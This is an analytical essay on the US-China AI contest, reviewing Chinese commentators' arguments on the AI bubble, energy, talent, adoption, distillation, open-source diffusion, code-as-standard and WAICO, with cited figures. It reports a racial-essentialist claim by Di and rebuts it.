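Di compares American AI developers to Daoists seeking immortality. He says the developers expect their general-purpose models to reach a "singularity", a sudden enlightenment after which AI outdoes the experts in every field and keeps improving itself. The Chinese, he says, don't believe in gods and are pursuing "AI plus", in which many companies each build systems for one setting, such as a mine, a port or a hospital, and earn money from customers early on. He was impressed by MegaRobo's automated laboratories, which run experiments around the clock, and by its factory café, where two robotic arms can make a thousand drinks a day.

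The contrast has some support. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. But companies may have other goals, and Di admits that DeepSeek and others are pursuing general-purpose AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese development to industry constraints as well as government policy. A developer short of chips has good reason to build small, specialised systems whatever it believes about the singularity, and might choose differently if it had more chips.

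Di also predicts that the AI bubble will burst. He compares the boom to 1999 and expects speculation to reach "hysteria" during the 2026–2030 plan before prices collapse. He advises investors to move into gold, silver and renminbi cash, and sees little prospect of profit at most well-known AI companies apart from Nvidia.

The American companies' accounts for the third quarter of 2026 only partly support his view. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) puts OpenAI's adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion. Customers are clearly willing to pay for these products, but it is much less certain that they will pay enough to cover the companies'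 spending. Anthropic alone has committed to spending about $895 billion in the future.

Even a crash might not help China much. Di himself says steady growth begins after a bubble bursts, and American companies dominated the internet after 2001. Chinese AI companies may be overpriced too, as executives and investors warned in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026). Rebecca Arcesati, who introduces Di's essay, thinks China's economy is built to tolerate inefficiency and falling profits, so a Chinese bubble could last longer.

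Di argues that American electricity generation has grown too slowly to supply new data centres, and that a Democratic programme of solar, wind and batteries would depend on Chinese suppliers. Li Cheng of the University of Hong Kong also thinks that China's energy and industrial applications could erode the American advantage, Chow reports in *US AI dominance vulnerable to China amid long-term ‘structural challenges’, scholar says*. Cheap electricity helps a country with inefficient chips, because the owner of a Chinese chip can still afford to run it even if it uses twice the power for the same work. But China also has to get enough chips, and extra power can't replace them.

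In his discussion of talent, Di claims that Chinese people have an innate gift for mathematics and AI algorithms, which he likens to a supposed gift of Black people for sprinting and basketball. His evidence is photographs of mathematics Olympiad winners and leading AI teams, which can't support the claim. Coaches select an Olympiad team of at most six from a huge number of pupils and then train them intensively, so the team's success isn't evidence of the average ability of a people. AI companies also recruit from a pool that universities and immigration rules have already filtered. The photographs can't show whether success comes from inheritance, schooling, family expectations or the number of people who enter the field. Huang wrote in the same month that the Chinese have almost the opposite trait, a cultural weakness in original work.

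Di is more persuasive about where talented people go. Higher American pay draws away many of the best, leaving China with a longer but somewhat less elite "bench". He thinks this outflow could decide the contest.

But Di thinks the decisive factors may be data and cash flow from users outside China and the United States. He also writes that competition between great powers may increasingly depend on whose institutions are more flexible and resilient, because AI will destroy jobs and create few new ones. Work would become a privilege, and governments would give the most to the groups that alarm them most, which he calls "distribution according to disruption". Di leaves open whether bottom-up competition or top-down control would handle this better, and he doesn't say how to recognise a flexible institution before the shock arrives. In his April speech, he looked forward to AI that would carry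 the leadership's directives straight to officials at every level. That might speed up the government's response, but it would leave less room for the local experiments Huang wants.

### Is China better at applying AI?

Hou Hong, a scholar at Peking University, takes a gloomier view in a commentary that Sinification published as *Why China Is Falling Behind in AI* (des Garets Geddes, 2026). In his introduction, the technology consultant Paul Triolo places Hou among those who think structural problems will keep Chinese companies behind their mostly American rivals. This group, which includes people inside large Chinese AI companies, expects these problems to matter especially as competition shifts from the best model to the strongest "ecosystem" for deploying AI and building on its use. If they are right, China is weak in the area where Huang and Di expect it to do well.

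One possible reason is that Chinese customers are reluctant to pay. Egypt Independent quotes Jenny Xiao, a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital, as saying that neither consumers nor companies in China pay for software. *The Realities of AI Start-ups in 2025* links this to China's lower wages. Suppose a program costs $1,000 a year and saves 2% of an employee's time. It saves $2,000 if the employee costs $100,000 a year, but only $600, less than its price, if the employee costs $30,000.

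Weak sales then leave less money to invest. ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants* summarises an article from the Chinese outlet Jinduan, which describes a vicious circle: low adoption reduces the return on AI investment, and low returns put China further behind. Jinduan says many Chinese internet companies use the export controls as an excuse for spending too little. That seems too harsh, given how hard it is to buy the best chips. Their spending is still large by most standards. AI Frontiers' *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races* estimates that ByteDance invested $21 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, and Alibaba announced a three-year, $53 billion plan.

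Ding (2024) raises a more basic objection in *China's AI Implementation Gap*. He distinguishes a country's ability to invent from its ability to spread an invention across many kinds of work, and argues that China is weak at the second, citing its limited adoption of earlier information technologies. This casts doubt on Huang's examples. A railway ministry can build high-speed lines, and two or three companies can get a whole country to pay by phone, but AI has to fit into thousands of different workplaces, each with its own records and habits. In Guancha's *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* (2026), Cai Cuihong of Fudan University likewise lists application and industrialisation among China's challenges.

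Other observers disagree. The executives and investors in Shen's report thought China was ahead in getting AI applications to everyday users, and Li Cheng told Chow that lower costs had spread AI further through China's economy than in the United States. Some of this disagreement is over whether to count personal use or changes in how businesses work, since millions of people can use a free chatbot without their employers changing anything. Huang's argument depends on businesses changing, and the evidence for that is weaker.

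### The gap in late 2026

Chinese developers themselves were cautious in January. At the AGI-Next summit in Beijing that month, speakers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%, and one thought even that might be too optimistic, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team (not the economist) said his side had little computing power to spare. Tang Jie, the founder of the AI company Zhipu, also spoke. Stellar Moments' *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation*, a podcast summary, concludes from the discussion that the gap was widening.

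The Chinese company Moonshot then released Kimi K3, a very large model, on 16 July. In August, Kynge's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) described Chinese models as catching up with their American rivals. An Alibaba Cloud manager quoted by Shen had already put the lag at only "100 days", and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Both sources have an interest in reporting a small gap, but a lag of some months is a fair estimate for the best Chinese open-source models.

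A small gap in test scores can still mean a large practical difference. If one model gets 95% of a test right and another gets 92%, the second makes 60% more mistakes. In a long task, a single mistake can ruin the result. This may be why Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* finds Chinese models competitive overall but sees a large American lead in coding agents, which carry out programming tasks by themselves. It says that lead is unlikely to close soon, partly because chip shortages slow the cycle of testing and improvement.

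How Chinese developers got so close is also disputed. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale". Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Wang notes in *Shenzhen and China’s Technological Rise* that Chinese technology companies have faced accusations of theft before, notably Huawei in 2018.

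No published evidence settles how much distillation contributed. Distillation can pass on much of a model's skill, but it doesn't provide computing power or explain the architectural changes to which Huang attributes DeepSeek's low costs. If it was important, that would support his view that knowledge is hard to seal off, but it would also mean that going from 1 to 10 depends on access to someone else's invention, which American companies could restrict.

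The hardest problem for Huang and Di is that AI has started to invent things. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answer to hard optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof contains a completely new construction. That is a step from 0 to 1, and it came from the American pursuit of general ability that Di dismissed as a search for immortality. A country with weaker models may therefore also have weaker tools for research, though the proof doesn't show that Di's singularity is coming.

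Progress in the underlying models has also sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied OpenAI's records of how well its base models predict unseen text. It calculated that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. For now, this counts against Di's suggestion that AI may keep getting closer to its goal without reaching it. The figures cover only OpenAI, so they don't show whether Chinese developers have sped up too. If they have, "not losing" is still a realistic aim. Otherwise, wider use of AI in Chinese factories and hospitals would have to make up for a growing gap in the models themselves, and China's record of adoption so far gives little reason to expect that.

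## Spreading Chinese AI abroad: open source, standards and values

Several of these authors want Chinese AI to win abroad, but their goals differ. One goal is to gain users, another is to set technical standards (the shared formats that let products from different makers work together), and the most ambitious is to shape users' values. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a hospital in Nairobi might sort its records with a Chinese model, connect it to American software, and take no interest in Chinese politics.

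### Liu Shaoshan's four steps

Liu Shaoshan, a former engineer at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Baidu's American arm, directs a centre for embodied AI in Shenzhen and runs a robotics company. In *Going Global*, published in June 2025, he argues that American tariffs and technology restrictions have given Chinese AI an opening abroad. He quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who had told a Senate committee that the winner of the race would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most broadly.

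Liu's precedent is TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data on the internet. American military researchers developed it for ARPANET, the internet's forerunner. In March 1982 the Defense Department made it the standard for military communications, and on 1 January 1983 any computer on ARPANET that didn't support it lost its connection. The department's research agency also paid Stanford, Berkeley and the engineering company BBN to write versions for the main types of computer. Berkeley included TCP/IP in its widely used operating system, so anyone who installed the system got it too.

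Liu combines this history with Everett Rogers's 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*, which sorted people into five groups by how soon they adopt something new. Liu matches these groups to four steps for China.

| Adopters | What matters to them | Step for China | American precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | The most advanced technology | Match the best American models | ARPANET and TCP/IP |
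| Early adopters | Something they can try out and use | Release models, code and documentation | Free TCP/IP code |
| Early majority | Compatibility and an industry standard | Put Chinese interfaces, formats and tests into international standards | The 1983 switchover |
| Late majority and laggards | Trust | Send Chinese experts abroad | American engineers in standards groups |

Rogers held that adoption accelerates once the early majority joins in, so the third step matters most. The fourth step is oddly placed. By Liu's own account, American scholars founded the International Network Working Group, which prepared the way for TCP/IP, in 1972, so the experts came ten years before the mandate. If China followed that precedent, it would send people abroad at the start.

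Liu wants them to teach, open laboratories and found companies in emerging markets, especially in countries that belong to the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. This is unusual advice from someone the state has honoured under a programme for bringing talent home. It is also in tension with Di's worry about losing talent to the United States. The two could agree on sending researchers to emerging markets, but China has no obvious way to stop them from later moving to the United States.

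Liu thinks China has nearly completed the first step, because DeepSeek's R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. He is more critical of its progress on the others. He writes that Meta's Llama 2 models had more downloads on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models, than all Chinese open-source models combined. Most shared tools for robot developers come from ROS, an American-led project, and Chinese alternatives have attracted few outside contributors. In the main international committee on AI standards, an American body provides the secretariat and a Chinese expert leads only one of the five working groups.

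He therefore proposes a "Chinese Hugging Face" that would offer models, applications and the software connecting them in one place. Parts of it already exist. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, notes that Alibaba launched a model-sharing site, ModelScope, in 2022, and that China has promoted Gitee as an alternative to GitHub, the American code-sharing site. A Chinese platform would protect developers in China if they lost access to foreign ones. It would do less to attract foreigners, who can already find Chinese models on Hugging Face, where Liu advises Chinese developers to publish.

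### Code as standard

Liu wants to bypass the standards committees because China has little influence in them. Chinese developers would write a standard into free software and ship that software in Chinese machines. He calls this "code-as-standard" and suggests starting with AIRSHIP, an open-source robotics project he is involved in.

Suppose a Chinese company sells delivery robots to a hospital group in Indonesia. The robots come with free, open-source software that sets the message format for reporting their position, receiving jobs and opening lift doors. The hospital's programmers connect their lifts and pharmacy records to it. Two years later, a Japanese company offers robots that would save the hospital $40,000, but they use a different format, and rewriting the connections would cost $60,000. The hospital keeps the Chinese robots or asks the Japanese company to support the Chinese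 format. If enough buyers do the same, the format becomes a standard without a committee vote. The Chinese company could still lose the next sale, because competitors can copy the open-source format for free.

The comparison with TCP/IP is weakest on power. The Defense Department controlled the network and could disconnect anyone who refused to switch. Beijing can give orders to its own ministries, and perhaps attach conditions to projects it finances abroad, but it can't disconnect an Indonesian hospital that refuses. Computers on a network also have to share a protocol to communicate, so each new user of TCP/IP gave others a reason to adopt it, whereas two companies can do business while using different AI models. Liu's plan suits robots better than language models, because robots have to work with lifts, doors and other robots.

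Later history does support his emphasis on free code. In 1990 the US government began requiring its agencies to buy network products that followed OSI, a rival set of protocols backed by international standards bodies. TCP/IP won anyway, largely because it was cheap, available and already working.

### Encircling the cities from the countryside

Di cares more about markets than about committees. Mao built up strength in rural China before attacking the cities, and Di sees open-source AI as a similar way to gather countries and developers around China while American companies try to build monopolies. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and Di thinks whichever side can use their data and earn money from the most of them will improve its AI fastest.

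He would use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get Chinese AI into these countries' cars, homes, schools, hospitals and even armed forces, at a loss if necessary. He hopes for a "price revolution" like the one Chinese factories brought to manufactured goods. Luong reports that by January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 already cost just $1.20 per million tokens (words or parts of words), against $4.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the same score on a combined index of tests.

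Arcesati thinks the "land and data grab" that Di urges is already starting. She wonders whether Washington's shift from restricting exports of computing power to promoting American AI abroad might accidentally help Chinese competitors. For example, a foreign data centre full of Nvidia chips can run a free Chinese model as easily as an American one. She also suggests that China's restrictions on mineral exports may have brought the world closer to the dependence on cheap Chinese AI that Di envisages.

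Di's plan fits poorly with his praise for Chinese AI companies that earn money from customers early. Selling abroad at a loss would make these companies depend on the state rather than on customers, and could start the kind of price war that critics see in legacy chips.

### What a downloaded model gives back

The data and cash flow that Di wants depend on how foreigners use a model. If they use the maker's own app or paid service, their questions pass through its servers and it can charge them. If they download the model and run it on their own machines, the maker receives neither data nor payment. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, explain that an "open-weight" model comes with only its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, while a strictly open-source model also includes its code and training data. Many models that these authors call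 open source are only open-weight, but users can run either kind without the maker.

Another company can also host an open-source model and keep the revenue. Fireworks AI, a Californian start-up, runs Chinese open-source models for large companies outside China. Its annualised revenue has passed $1 billion, an investor says in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026).

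Companies that release open models benefit when outside developers adapt them and report faults. Luong counts more than 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face. Chinese companies also build on one another's releases. DeepSeek made one of its smaller reasoning models from Qwen, and ByteDance turned another Qwen model into a popular tool for captioning videos. But American developers can use the same improvements. A well-known model also helps a young company attract staff, investors and customers.

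Some Chinese companies use free models as advertising. *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (Ngai and Leung, 2026) quotes Chloe Fang, an AI entrepreneur, who says these companies use open source as a "global hook" and later release better closed models. The article puts China's software market at about a quarter of America's $237 billion, which gives them a strong reason to look for customers abroad. One of them, 01.AI, supplies a mining company in Perth with AI agents that schedule trains and write purchase orders. Services like this earn money, and the connected cars and household robots on Di's list could also send back data. But foreign regulators may object, and a Chinese lawyer told Yicai Global that data rules had become a major obstacle to expansion.

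### Whose values does a model carry?

In his April 2025 speech, Di went further and described competition over AI models as a contest for dominance over global political ideology. He reasoned that people ask language models about good and evil, image generators influence what they find beautiful, and video models supply their stories. He therefore called control of AI a matter of survival for the Communist Party and the nation. He saw three competing ideologies: the declining liberalism of the US Democrats, the elitist "right-wing accelerationism" of Silicon Valley figures such as Peter Thiel, and China's "centre-left accelerationism", which he said develops technology quickly but makes capital serve ordinary people.

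Di's main example is a businessman who exports Chinese short-video formats, including one in which a billionaire falls in love with a woman past menopause. To suit his customers' tastes, the businessman uses AI to find out which plots appeal to women in their forties, hires Western writers, moves the action from Shenzhen to Los Angeles and replaces fox spirits with vampires. James Farquharson, who introduces the speech for Sinification, doubts that such videos convey distinctly Chinese values. He also cites Wang Wen, a colleague of Di's, who considers China's internet barrier, the Great Firewall, an obstacle to influence abroad.

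Open-source models are also a poor tool for shaping values, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to give different answers. But Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, tells Ngai and Leung that this same freedom to add and remove things gains foreigners' trust.

The contrast between two national ideologies is too simple. In ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, Jeffrey Ding criticised the "overly crude comparisons" in a *Beijing Cultural Review* editorial that set America's profit-driven technology companies against a human-centred DeepSeek. The same criticism applies to Di's claim that Chinese companies "uniformly" choose open source while American ones generally don't. Luong cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that American developers had released 622 open models by 2025 and Chinese developers 337. OpenAI released two open models in August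 2025, the month before Di's essay appeared. Di was right, though, that some American companies, including Meta, were retreating from open source.

Zheng Yongnian doubts that a Chinese model is Chinese in the sense Di needs. In a September 2025 interview, reprinted in Sinification's *Sinicising AI*, he argues that DeepSeek produces knowledge just as ChatGPT does, by absorbing and distilling existing writing. He says the best research appears in English, even when the researchers are Chinese, and Chinese social scientists rely on theories that Western scholars developed to explain Western societies. For example, a model might analyse Chinese associations in terms of "civil society", which Zheng thinks implies opposition to the state. He considers this wrong for China, where he sees no clear boundary between state and society, and prefers the term "active society".

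According to Luong, China's National Data Administration reports that Chinese-language text makes up 60–80% of the training data of most domestic models, which seems to count against Zheng's view. Zheng could reply that Chinese text often contains Western theory, and he mocks economics books that just replace "Western" with "Chinese" in the title. But if the language of the training data doesn't settle the matter, it is hard to know what would show that a model had escaped Western frameworks.

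Zheng's remedy is to write better social science about China's own history and experience, such as its reduction of poverty, and to train models on it. He would keep Western methods, as the anthropologist Fei Xiaotong did in *Peasant Life in China*. Di uses the slogan "encircling the cities from the countryside" as a plan for winning markets, while Zheng cites it as an example of Mao revising a European theory of urban revolution after it had failed in China.

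Zheng warns scholars against closing off exchange and talking only to themselves. He says Chinese readers accepted Western theories because they found them convincing, so Chinese theories must also convince foreigners. Farquharson, who also introduces this interview, questions whether such openness can last while China aims for an "autonomous knowledge system". Censorship is a more practical difficulty because, as Luong notes, the constant deletion of Chinese webpages removes some of the material a more Chinese model could learn from.

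Zheng also wants lighter regulation of new technology, though not of labour rights or the environment. He places China between the United States and the European Union in how heavily it regulates, and sees "some overregulation". He points to Manus, an AI start-up that moved from Wuhan to Singapore. Meta bought Manus in December 2025, and Luong writes that Chinese authorities were reportedly investigating possible violations of export rules. Such an investigation may discourage other founders from leaving, or lead them to leave sooner.

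### Who uses Chinese models?

Liu's complaint about Llama was soon out of date. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, a month after his essay. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million, with Qwen accounting for most of the Chinese total. In February 2026, 70% of new adapted versions were based on Chinese models. Hugging Face (2026) reports a lower Chinese share across its whole site, 41% of downloads over the past year.

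Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Automated tests download small models repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and use it to serve millions of customers. Research papers are better evidence of deliberate choices. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined papers that rely on a single family of models and attributed 60.5% of their open-weight use to Chinese models.

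Token counts from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, measure use more directly. Chinese state media outlet Global Times reported in *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) that Chinese models handled 34.25 trillion tokens there in the week of 3–9 August 2026, compared with 9.17 trillion for American models. Low prices reduce the value of this lead. At January's prices for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, the Chinese tokens would have earned about $41 million and the American ones about $44 million, and companies hosting the open models would have kept some of the $41 million.

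The general public behaves differently from OpenRouter's customers, who are developers and can easily compare prices. Luong cites a RAND study in which American models received 93% of visits to the leading chatbot sites in August 2025. That December, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek 451 million. Chinese models have thus done much better among developers than among the ordinary users whose values Di hopes to influence. Some people use a Chinese model without knowing it, as Airbnb's customers may when they contact its Qwen-based chatbot, but their questions are probably about bookings rather than subjects on which a model's values would matter.

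This may also explain why censorship has hurt sales so little. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and other Chinese models have proved competitive abroad, although many observers expected censorship to hold them back after Baidu's Ernie Bot flopped in 2023. A programmer who wants help with code rarely needs the model's opinion on Chinese politics, though a school or newspaper has more reason to care. Among businesses' other worries, Luong mentions the privacy of data on Chinese servers and a US government finding that DeepSeek's models carry greater cybersecurity risks than comparable American ones.

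### Writing the rules

Beijing is also seeking more influence over how governments regulate AI. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). At a conference the next day, Xi Jinping presented it as a response to calls from the Global South. UN secretary-general António Guterres told the same conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

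Xi also promised support for open-source models and called AI an "international public good". Lim and Wen report that many analysts see WAICO as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. WAICO may well appeal to governments that feel left out of American plans. But the aims Xinhua lists, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, are very general and do not oblige members to adopt Chinese models or technical formats. Indonesia's government, for example, can belong to WAICO while Indonesian companies keep buying from OpenAI.
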